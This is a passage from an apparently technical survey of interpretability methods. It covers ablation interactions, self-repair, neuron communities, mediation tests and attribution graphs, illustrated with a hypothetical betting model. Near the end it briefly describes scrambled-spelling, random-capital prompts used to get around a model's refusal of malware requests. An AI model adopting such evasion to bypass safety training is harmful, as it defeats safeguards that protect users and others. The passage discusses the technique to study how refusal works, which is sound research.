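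Each task combined a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as "capital of". The researchers ablated the feature group for one concept or relation, amplified the group for another, and counted how often the model's answer matched the amplified group. In one test, they asked for China's currency but switched the country to Nigeria and the relation to language. The model gave "English" a probability of 96%.

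| What the researchers altered | Success when switching the concept | Relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups, country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Single strongest features, country facts | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Groups, word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Groups, verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%. Ablating the country groups left accuracy on verb transformations at 100% and reduced translation accuracy only to 93%. The verb groups were much less specific, and ablating them reduced accuracy on country facts to 73%.

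These results show that many of the groups affect the answers, but groups could outperform single features just because the features' independent effects add up. Some groups may consist largely of copies of one signal, since the method selects features that correlate very highly between adjacent layers, and the group for China spans nearly all the layers. The researchers also chose and combined groups partly by hand, so the success rates are not representative of the groups the algorithm produces on its own.

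*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* shows that groups of features can be coherent without capturing causes. The study examined Geneformer, an 18-layer model trained on gene activity in single cells. In each layer, it linked features whose PMI exceeded a threshold derived from shuffled data, then ran Leiden at a resolution of 1. It found 6 to 12 modules per layer, 141 in total, with clear themes such as cell division, immune signalling and metabolism. No module spanned more than one layer.

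The modules contained at least 96% of the active features in every layer. In the first layer, six modules held 4,577 features, an average of more than 760 each. The paper warns that when so few modules cover nearly all the features, sharing a module may be almost unavoidable. Between 97% and 99.8% of features had a partner in a later layer with a PMI above 3, or more than eight times the chance rate. This is not very informative either, because each feature had thousands of possible partners and needed only one.

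To test whether the features captured cause and effect between genes, the study used cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. Suppression altered at least one feature for 92 of 100 genes. Forty-eight of the genes were transcription factors, which control the activity of other genes. The altered features matched the factor's known targets for only three of these. Training the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the number to five, but none of the original three was among them. The database of known targets is incomplete, so the true number may be higher.

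The modules therefore reflect which genes tend to be active together and provide little information about which genes control which. This result concerns the model's knowledge of biology, and the features in a module could still jointly affect the model's predictions. The study ablated features only one at a time, so it did not test whether the features in any of the 141 modules act together.

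## Testing a group by removing its members singly and together

Removing a whole candidate network at once can have a large effect even if its features contribute independently. To test for coordination, researchers therefore also remove the features one at a time, on the same prompts, and compare the results.

### The interaction between two features

Let $E(A)$ be the fall in the behaviour when a researcher removes feature $A$, and $E(A,B)$ the fall when the researcher removes both $A$ and $B$. The interaction is

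$$I(A,B)=E(A,B)-E(A)-E(B)$$

The interaction between two features is the effect of removing both minus the sum of the effects of removing each alone. If it is zero, the effects are additive. A positive interaction usually indicates redundancy. The interaction is negative when each removal alone already destroys some of the same effect, which happens with synergy but also with chains and copied signals.

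For example, with the hypothetical betting pair from the first section, the intact model raises its bet on 60 of 100 prompts, and it would raise on 20 without any contribution from the pair.

| Arrangement | Effect of removing early feature | Later feature | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate additive contributions | 15 | 25 | 40 | 0 |
| One signal, copied | 40 | 25 | 40 | −25 |
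| Common cause | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0 | 40 | +40 |
| Chain | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |
| Synergy | 40 | 40 | 40 | −40 |

The interaction can be zero even when only the later feature contributes, as in the common-cause case. If the interaction is negative, measuring the later feature's activity after removing the earlier one again distinguishes synergy from a chain or a copied signal.

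The sign depends on whether the researcher removes the features or starts with both removed and adds them back. Adding them back gives the opposite sign from the same four runs, so synergy is positive. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses this convention. Papers also differ in their terms. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses "redundancy" for joint effects smaller than the sum, but when one feature backs up another, removing both has an effect larger than the sum.

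An interaction is also harder to measure than a single effect, because it combines four measured rates. With 100 prompts in each run, the standard error in the redundancy example is about 9 percentage points if the runs are independent. Using the same prompts in all four runs usually reduces this error. Aghilar and colleagues also reuse the random replacement values, so much of the noise cancels.

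### Why the scale matters

Two features can be additive on one scale and interact on another. Suppose the model raises its bet with probability 0.98, and removing either feature lowers the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 2. Removing both lowers the log-odds by 4, so the interaction is zero on this scale.

| Features removed | Log-odds of a raise | Probability | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
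| None | 3.89 | 0.980 | |
| Either one | 1.89 | 0.869 | 0.111 |
| Both | −0.11 | 0.473 | 0.507 |

Measured in probability, the interaction is $0.507-0.111-0.111=0.285$, which looks like redundancy because the starting probability was so high that removing one feature had little effect. If the probability starts at 0.5 instead, removing either feature lowers it by 0.381 and removing both lowers it by 0.482, so the interaction is −0.280 and the same pair looks synergistic. Averaging over prompts with high and middling starting probabilities could cancel the two distortions.

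Cross-entropy loss, the negative log-probability of the correct token, is nonlinear too. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) split the contribution of each of 50 features in Pythia-1.4B into two perpendicular parts and removed them one feature at a time. Summed over the features, removing one part raised the loss by 0.564 and removing the other raised it by 2.347, for a total of 2.911. Removing both parts of each feature together raised it by only 2.676.

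Many studies use KL divergence, which measures how far the model's new probabilities are from the original ones and is zero if nothing has changed. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change. If two features push the output equally far in the same direction, removing both will therefore produce about four times the KL divergence of removing either alone, or twice the sum of the two separate removals, even if the features are not redundant.

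The choice of measure can affect how important a group appears. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removed a group of co-active attention heads from Pythia 1B and compared the effect with that of removing random groups. The rise in loss was 1.95 standard deviations above the random-group average, while the correct token's logit was 52.5 standard deviations below its random-group average. Xu suggests that later components partly restore the output. Alternatively, the removal may have lowered many tokens' logits by similar amounts, which would leave their probabilities, and so the loss, almost unchanged.

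For a choice between two actions, log-odds are a sensible main scale, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logits are nearly linear in its final value. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results, and also report probabilities, since these determine how often the model misbehaves. Some interactions don't depend on the choice of scale. If removing either member of a pair alone has no effect on a prompt but removing both does, the pair is redundant on every scale that preserves the order of outcomes.

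### Necessity, sufficiency and random groups

A group of features is necessary for a behaviour if removing it changes the behaviour more than removing comparable random groups does. This test does not show whether any single member is necessary. If two members are redundant, removing either one alone may leave the behaviour unchanged. A group is sufficient within a stated part of the model if the behaviour survives when the researcher removes everything else in that part. The researcher needs to state the part because the rest of the model still runs. For example, twelve features may be sufficient among the features of three layers while depending on attention heads in thirty other layers.

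Tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) considers several components that each carry enough information to change the model's answer. Patching in any one of them from another run changes the answer, so each is sufficient in that sense, but removing any one has no effect because the others remain. A group that is sufficient but not necessary therefore probably has a backup outside it. If a group is necessary but not sufficient, it depends on something the researcher has left out.

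The minimum control is to remove random groups of the same size, which should also match the candidate group in activity. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) removed nine SAE features that its method had linked to learning a task from examples in the prompt, and accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. When it removed random groups with similar activation frequency and strength, accuracy averaged 93.6% across 20 groups.

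*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) used a different control for a vision model. The control disturbed the network at the same place and by the same amount as removing a block, but was unrelated to what the block computed. Later parts of the network compensated for the loss of a block's content, and the size of the disturbance alone did not explain this compensation.

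One of Xu's five groups failed the comparison with random groups. It came from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. The clustering in that model agreed with known types of attention head 3.05 standard deviations better than chance, but removing the group improved the model's loss. Removing the other four groups, which came from the ordinary models OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, did cause damage. For example, removing a group of five heads in OLMo's first layer raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random groups from the same layer. However, OLMo had answered only 1% of those prompts correctly before the removal, and Xu used only five random groups for each test. Five controls cannot give a p-value below one in six without assumptions about their distribution.

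A random group may contain nothing that affects the behaviour, so if removing the candidate group has a larger effect, that shows the group matters but not that its members work together. A better comparison for testing that is a set of features that each pass the single-feature test but come from different candidate networks. If those features interact just as strongly, the interactions don't support the grouping. Random groups are still useful for checking that the interaction does not come just from disturbing the model more.

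### Self-repair

Removing a component can change what the remaining ones do. *The Hydra Effect* measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the correct answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. For middle layers, the two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that some researchers had suspected as the cause.

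The best-known example is in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads help write "Mary" after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the logit advantage of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because other heads take over. Removing the three along with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

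Gong and colleagues use this to search for backups. They remove a known set $S$, then measure how much the effect of removing another component $u$ has grown:

$$\big[E(S\cup\{u\})-E(S)\big]-E(u)$$

This is the interaction formula with the whole set $S$ in place of $A$, so it includes every interaction between $u$ and the members of $S$, including those that involve several members at once. In practice they measure the size of the change across the model's whole output. The search needs only two runs for each candidate on a given set of prompts. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups were responding to the loss of those particular heads.

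The label "backup" needs testing too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the same circuit by replacing heads' outputs with values from a different prompt. One backup head's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the three main heads were replaced, an interaction of +0.26. Three others, which earlier work had described as behaving much like the main heads, had interactions with the main heads of at most 0.02 in magnitude, so they contributed about the same amount whether or not the main heads were replaced.

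A positive interaction can also come from a component that opposes the behaviour. Suppose feature $A$ adds 50 raises per 100 prompts and feature $C$, which responds to $A$, takes away 10 of them, so that the model raises 60 times instead of 20. Removing $A$ reduces the count by 40. Removing $C$ increases it by 10, so the effect of $C$ is −10. Removing both reduces the count by 40, which gives an interaction of $40-40+10=+10$. The interaction is positive because $C$'s opposition disappears along with $A$. This makes $C$ look a little like a backup, but its negative individual effect distinguishes it from one.

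Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of self-repair works like this. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed those neurons by graded amounts $\lambda$, where 1 is the normal value and −1 is the value for the opposite answer, and measured how much a later component $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. Between those limits the contribution followed nearly a straight line:

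$$E_r(\lambda)=\mathrm{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the main neurons. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would have stayed flat and then risen. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope, meaning they supported the verdict more, or opposed it less, as the main signal weakened. Another 16 passed the signal on. The study covered one task and mostly components whose output weights favoured or suppressed words for truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) found layers correcting one another several times on nearly every token in ordinary use, which supports the general idea.

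The straight line also means that the amount of apparent repair depends on the replacement value. If a neuron has the value 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, replacing the 3 with the average, 2, changes it by 1, while replacing it with zero changes it by 3. Two studies that use different replacement values could therefore report very different interactions for the same pair.

Not every behaviour has a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models use to represent whether something is alive, then searched the remaining connections again. It found almost nothing that could do the same job, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. After removing a candidate group, researchers should therefore screen the remaining features again, including any that had no effect in the intact model. The worked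 case on refusal includes features that become important only after others are removed.

### When there are too many combinations

A group of 20 features has more than a million subsets. Removing each feature and each pair takes only 210 runs, plus one with the model intact, but can miss larger interactions. If any one of three features is enough to make the model raise its bet, removing one or two of them changes nothing, and every pairwise interaction is zero. The three-way interaction is

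$$I(A,B,C)=E(A,B,C)-E(A,B)-E(A,C)-E(B,C)+E(A)+E(B)+E(C)$$

and equals the full effect of removing all three. Researchers should therefore always include the removal of the whole group. If its effect differs from the total of the single effects and pairwise interactions, larger combinations matter.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* tested all seven combinations of removals for eight triplets of SAE features in a model of gene activity. The same researcher had earlier tested 20 pairs and found that the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the individual effects. The triplets followed the same pattern, but eight triplets, mostly of features related by biological function, are too few to show that larger synergies are rare.

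*Random subsets* cover more combinations. The researcher removes a random selection of features in each run, sets $z_i=1$ for each removed feature and 0 for the rest, and fits

$$Y=Y_0-\sum_i E_i\,z_i-\sum_{i<j} I_{ij}\,z_i z_j$$

where $Y$ is the measured behaviour. For 20 features this has 211 coefficients, so a thousand or so random subsets can estimate them all, if the behaviour is not too noisy. Removing half the features at a time takes the model far from its normal state. Removing fewer keeps it closer but gives less information about backups that appear only after several losses.

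A *factorial design* is a systematic way to choose which combinations of features to remove. A full design for six features has $2^6=64$ runs, one for each combination. The 32 runs that remove an even number of features are enough to separate all the single and pairwise effects, provided that interactions among four or more features are negligible. The design can also vary the prompt. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, crossed formality with emotion when testing the effects of a learned feature, and found a weak interaction between them ($p=0.027$). A betting study could use prompts that do and don't report a loss, and test each kind with and without a pair of features removed.

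*Shapley values* divide the joint effect among the features. The researcher removes the features one after another in a random order, records how much each removal adds to the damage, and averages over many orders. This gives a redundant feature some credit even if removing it alone does nothing, but it doesn't show how the features combine. For example, removing both features reduces raises by 40 in either betting pair. The whole drop comes with the second removal in the redundant pair and with the first in the synergistic pair, so averaging over the orders gives every feature a Shapley value of 20.

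Aghilar and colleagues avoid this by recording a feature's smallest gain, its largest gain and its gain when added alone, instead of a single average. Redundancy is the gain alone minus the smallest gain, and synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone. In the betting example, a redundant feature has a gain of 40 alone and 0 when its partner is present, so its redundancy is 40 and its synergy is 0. A synergistic feature has a gain of 0 alone and 40 when its partner is present, so its redundancy is 0 and its synergy is 40. They tested every combination of ten attention heads in GPT-2 this way. With larger groups they have to sample combinations and may miss the one in which a feature adds least, so the method can make a replaceable feature look unique.

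### Goodfire's neuron communities

The largest test of groups so far comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (November 2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of MLP neurons that repeatedly contribute to the same kind of prediction. They did not specify any behaviours in advance.

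The researchers ran ten million prompts through the model, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the model's top next token, using activation times gradient, and listed the top five neurons in each layer. They then counted how often each pair of neurons appeared in the same prompt's lists. Because influential neurons often appear together by chance, they converted each count into a z-score and kept pairs with at least five joint appearances and a z-score of at least 8. They used the Leiden algorithm, at six resolutions, to divide the resulting graph into communities. They removed 17 "always on" neurons, which appeared in the lists for more than 20% of prompts, and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

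The researchers tested the communities on about ten million new prompts. Each test zeroed some neurons in a chosen set of layers and measured the KL divergence from the model's original prediction.

| Test | MLP neurons removed in the chosen layers | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
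| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

Without the layer test, any community would look sufficient in layers that hardly affect the prompt.

For 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. Requiring the same community to pass across at least four layers reduced this to 8.7%, and across at least twelve to 3.3%. As a baseline, the researchers compared real communities with shuffled ones in a smaller search on one million prompts. They shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping each community's size and layers. The real communities covered 9.94% of the prompts and the shuffled ones 2.91%. Even random groupings have many chances to pass because there are so many communities and sets of layers, and a shuffled community may need only one powerful neuron to pass.

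The communities account for only part of each prediction, since attention and all the other layers remain active. Most communities have narrow functions. A language model sorted those found at one resolution by function, and labelled 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "each other" and 19.5% as suppressing or promoting particular tokens. It labelled only 3.7% as involving retrieval or computation, which includes arithmetic and copying from the prompt.

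One community of six neurons, each in a different layer from 2 to 14, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". The researchers tested it on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an". Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave 0.053. Removing everything except the always-on neurons gave 3.15, less than removing the six alone. Some of the other neurons must therefore shift the output away from the correct answer once the six are gone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, where removing all 144 attention heads did less damage than removing only the 26 in the name-copying circuit.

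To see how the six neurons combine, Shilov and colleagues removed every subset of them on 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. They had already removed the other MLP neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones.

| Members removed | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All except layer 14 | 0.68 |
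| All six | 4.56 |

Removing either the layer-5 or the layer-14 neuron alone adds at most about 0.01, while removing both adds 0.59, so their interaction is strongly positive. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally but can partly replace one another. The layer-14 neuron has the largest effect on its own, but the others can compensate for its removal.

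On the log-odds scale, though, the neurons' effects may add. Suppose the intact model puts nearly all its probability on vowel-initial words, and removing neurons only shifts probability from these to other words. The KL divergence is then $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability left on vowel-initial words. With all six neurons removed, $q$ is about 0.01 and the log-odds are about −4.6. With only the layer-14 neuron present, $q$ is about 0.5 and the log-odds are about zero, so that neuron adds about 4.6. The other published averages imply that the layer-5 neuron adds about 3.9, the layer-12 neuron 2.2, and the remaining three together 2.5.

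If these contributions add, removing the layer-14 neuron would still leave the group with a log-odds of about 4, so $q$ would be 0.98. The KL divergence would rise by only about 0.02, close to what the researchers observed. This calculation is not conclusive because it uses averages over 100 prompts. Measuring the log-odds directly for all 64 subsets would show whether each neuron's contribution changes when others are removed, or whether the contributions simply add up to more than the model needs.

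Another community, with seven neurons in four layers from 23 to 27, helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the file name "Delta.exe" in a warning about malware. Removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the average KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. That single removal disables the community, whereas disabling the "an" community takes several, even though both pass the same group tests.

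The method may not carry over directly to risk-related features. It used neurons instead of SAE features, and it examined only the final token of each prompt, so it would miss a loss feature active only on earlier tokens. Leiden put each neuron in only one community at each resolution, which may have split up some mechanisms, so more than the reported 10.3% of predictions may depend on small groups. Shilov and colleagues did not study risky behaviour, and a decision to raise a bet or refuse a request may depend on more of the model than the choice of a word after "an".

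## Tracing how a feature in one layer influences features in later layers

Researchers remove a group of features to measure their joint effect on behaviour. To test whether one feature influences another in a later layer, they alter the earlier feature and measure how the later one changes. They then have to find out how much of the effect on behaviour depends on that influence.

### The mediation test

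The researcher first records both features and the behaviour in an ordinary run, then removes the earlier feature and lets the rest of the model respond. If this changes the later feature more than removing matched control features does, the earlier feature influences the later one. Finally, the researcher removes the earlier feature again but holds the later one at its value from the ordinary run. Any part of the removal's effect on the behaviour that now disappears depended on the later feature, which statisticians call a mediator.

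The numbers in this example are invented. A model plays the betting game, and researchers have found a layer-8 feature for a recent loss, a layer-14 feature for winning money back and a layer-20 feature for raising the bet.

| Run | Loss feature | Win-back feature | Raise feature | Raises per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing altered | 10 | 6 | 8 | 60 |
| Loss removed | 0 | 1 | 3 | 25 |
| Loss removed, win-back held | 0 | 6 | 7 | 49 |
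| Loss removed, raise held | 0 | 1 | 8 | 55 |
| Loss removed, both held | 0 | 6 | 8 | 55 |

Removing the loss feature reduces the number of raises by 35. With the win-back feature held at 6, the reduction is only 11, so 24 of the 35 depend on the win-back feature. With the raise feature held at 8 instead, the reduction is 5, so 5 of the 35 come from a route that bypasses the raise feature. The reduction is still 5 when both features are held, which suggests that the win-back feature affects the bet only through the raise feature. The remaining 6 come from a route from the loss feature to the raise feature that bypasses the win-back feature. A route that seems to bypass a feature may instead carry part of that feature's signal that the SAE failed to capture.

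The researcher can also run the test in reverse, by leaving the loss feature alone and setting the win-back feature to 1, its value when the loss feature is removed. The raises would fall from 60 to 36, again a difference of 24. The two versions agree because the effects in this example are additive.

The two tests disagree if the later features are redundant. Suppose the loss feature activates two later features, either of which is enough to produce the raise. If the researcher removes the loss feature but holds one of the later features at its normal value, all the raises return, so that feature seems to account for the whole effect. In the reverse test, turning off the same feature changes nothing, so it seems to have no effect. It is therefore worth running both tests and, if they disagree, altering the two later features together.

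One more run can show whether the signal reaches the raise feature directly or through a chain of intermediate layers. The researcher removes the loss feature while freezing the outputs of all layers between the two features. If the raise feature still falls, the residual stream carried the signal directly. If it stays at 8, at least one layer in between had to respond to the loss feature.

Removing one feature shows its effect on every later feature at once, so mapping the influences among 441 features would take 441 removals. Holding a later feature fixed requires a separate run for each pair, and there could be tens of thousands of pairs. Researchers therefore usually estimate the links first and run the full test only on the most promising ones.

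### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used gradients to estimate how features in one layer influence features in later layers. They studied how Pythia-70M chooses between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, and treated every feature at every token position as a node in a graph.

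They scored each node by attribution, taking the reference value from a matched prompt, such as one with "teachers" in place of "teacher". A single gradient gave estimates that were too small in the earliest layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten steps between the node's original and reference values.

For a link from an earlier node $u$ to a later node $d$, the estimate multiplies two gradients:

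$$\text{effect through } u\to d\;\approx\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,\left(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}}\right)$$

where $m$ measures the behaviour and the last term is the change in the earlier node. In the invented example, removing the loss feature changes it by −10. Each unit of the loss feature adds 0.5 to the win-back feature, and each unit of the win-back feature adds 4.8 raises. The product is −24, the same as in the mediation test.

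The link from the loss feature to the raise feature needs a correction because its product, $6\times0.5\times(-10)=-30$, includes 24 raises that go through the win-back feature. Subtracting them leaves −6 for the direct link. Marks and colleagues make this kind of subtraction for links between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, where effects can also pass through attention and the MLP.

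The SAEs in this study missed 1–15% of the variation in the model's activity. The team kept the missing part at each place in the model as an extra node, called an error term. When they removed the error terms for the residual stream, the circuits could no longer reproduce much of the model's performance.

To score a circuit $C$, they replaced every node outside it with its average value and calculated

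$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the result for the full model and $m(\varnothing)$ the result with every node averaged. A score of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full performance. To measure completeness, they applied the same formula to everything outside the circuit. The ideal score there is 0, and a higher one indicates that some nodes outside the circuit can do the same job.

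Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of individual neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. These scores exclude the first layers because nodes there respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. Setting only a few of the circuit's nodes to their average values eliminated the model's performance.

The team examined by hand a smaller circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". One route detected whether the subject was singular or plural and promoted matching verbs. The other used features that mark the clause's boundaries to move that information to the end of the clause. This circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.21, which means that much of the mechanism lay outside it.

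Both scores depend on which nodes the researchers keep, so they test the choice of features. The links between the features remain gradient estimates, and a high faithfulness score doesn't confirm them.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues avoid the errors that nonlinear MLPs cause in gradient estimates by building a *replacement model*, in which the features of a cross-layer transcoder replace the MLPs. Their largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

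The transcoder alone is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so researchers build a closer version of the model for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt as fixed amounts. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from the others, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The resulting *local replacement model* gives exactly the original output on that prompt.

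With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions. The contribution from a source feature $s$ to a later target feature $t$ is the weight of the edge between them:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell}\left(w^{\mathrm{dec},\ell}_{s}\right)^{\top}J_\ell\,w^{\mathrm{enc}}_{t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the source's activation, $w^{\mathrm{dec},\ell}_{s}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $w^{\mathrm{enc}}_{t}$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry the signal between them. If both features are at the same token and attention contributes nothing, the weight is the source's activation times the dot product of its decoder and the target's encoder, apart from rescaling.

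Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the source has an activation of 4 and the match is 0.3, so the edge weight is 1.2. The target's other inputs add up to 0.9, and it becomes active only if its total input exceeds 1.5. With the source present, the total is 2.1 and the target is active. Removing the source reduces the input by a little over half, to 0.9, which switches the target off completely. An edge weight measures the source's contribution to the target's input, and removing the source can change the target's activation by a much larger or smaller proportion.

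Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of each edge and scales the edges into every node so that they sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ contains these scaled edges, then $A^2$ contains the strength of all two-step paths, $A^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of each node on every other is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

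By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which is usually about a tenth of the nodes. Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other will both look influential.

Researchers then combine features with similar roles into *supernodes*. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different capitalizations and contexts. All three had positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers treated them as one unit. No automatic clustering method they tried produced all the groupings they needed, so supernodes depend partly on the researcher's judgement. Features in the same supernode may not influence each other at all.

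### Testing the graph by intervention

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may work differently from the original model. To test a graph, Ameisen and colleagues change a feature in the original model and measure how later features and the output change. They usually do this with *constrained patching*. They calculate the MLP outputs with the feature altered, hold those outputs fixed through a chosen range of layers, and let later layers compute normally.

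A direct edge will almost always pass this test. The experiment keeps attention frozen and adds the source's decoder direction to the stream, so the change in the target's input comes from the same sum that produced the edge weight. If a graph shows a path from the loss feature through the win-back feature to the raise feature, suppressing the loss feature will almost certainly lower the win-back feature. A fall in the raise feature and in the number of raises would be much better evidence for the path.

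In some of the tests, features influenced the answer through parallel routes. To complete "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the 18-layer model used one set of features for Michael Jordan and another for the word "sport". Suppressing either set greatly reduced the score for "basketball" but had a comparatively small effect on the other set, so there was little sign that either depended on the other.

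Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59 using parallel routes, one for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. The routes met only in later features that depended on both. When researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the last-digit route changed, the approximate-size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95.

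Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature, so the graphs are useful for choosing which links to test. They are less reliable for links that span many layers. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the local replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over later layers. A predicted link from layer 8 to layer 20 therefore needs more checking than one from layer 8 to layer 10.

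The case studies also used strong interventions. The researchers often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change the answer, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. These results are better evidence for the direction of an influence than for its size.

### What open tools can do

Researchers outside Anthropic can now run the whole procedure on open models. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe a library that calculates, prunes and displays attribution graphs and performs interventions. They tested it on models with up to 14 billion parameters. A version on the website Neuronpedia requires no programming.

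The library can trace a graph back from the difference between two possible next tokens, which would suit a choice between raising a bet and keeping it the same. To intervene, the user lists the features to change, with a layer, token position and new value for each. The library returns the new feature activations as well as the new output, so researchers can use it for mediation tests. Its default method, iterative patching, recalculates the features at each layer, so it includes knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but reconstruction errors can also accumulate.

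A graph requires a transcoder for every layer, and training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released software for this and trained a transcoder on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers. The transcoder has about a million features and took 17 hours to train on eight H100 processors, or 136 processor-hours. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a larger one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 processor-hours.

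In graphs from the *CLT-Forge* transcoders, about 80% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt through features, and the rest came from error nodes. Training minimises reconstruction error, which is only a proxy for how well the replacement works. Draye and colleagues tried to directly optimise the share of influence traced through features, but the results were noisy and unstable.

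### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so a path cannot be traced back past them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to trace why Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and random capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not find what had activated the refusal features. Transcoders are trained mostly on ordinary text, so this problem may be worst for the unusual prompts that people use to get around a model's safety training.

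The method also does not explain how the model computes its attention patterns. The same model correctly chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. The validation experiments freeze attention too, so they cannot reveal the omission. Repeating an intervention with attention free to change would show how much of the effect the frozen version misses.

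Graphs normally include only active features, so they can also miss cases where one feature suppresses another. In a companion paper led by Jack Lindsey, Anthropic's researchers found that features for familiar people and facts switch off "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A loss feature could similarly make betting more likely by suppressing a caution feature, which would then be absent from the graph. Comparing prompts with and without a loss can identify suppressed features.

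Each graph also describes a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A link in one graph may therefore be missing from another, even when the behaviour is the same.

Using the weights between features across all prompts would avoid this, but many large weights connect features that are never active together. The researchers reduced this problem by weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together. However, this understates suppression, because a feature that reliably switches off another is rarely active at the same time. The neuron communities that Shilov and colleagues found do recur across many prompts, but the connections in their graph have no direction, so they don't show which neurons influence which.

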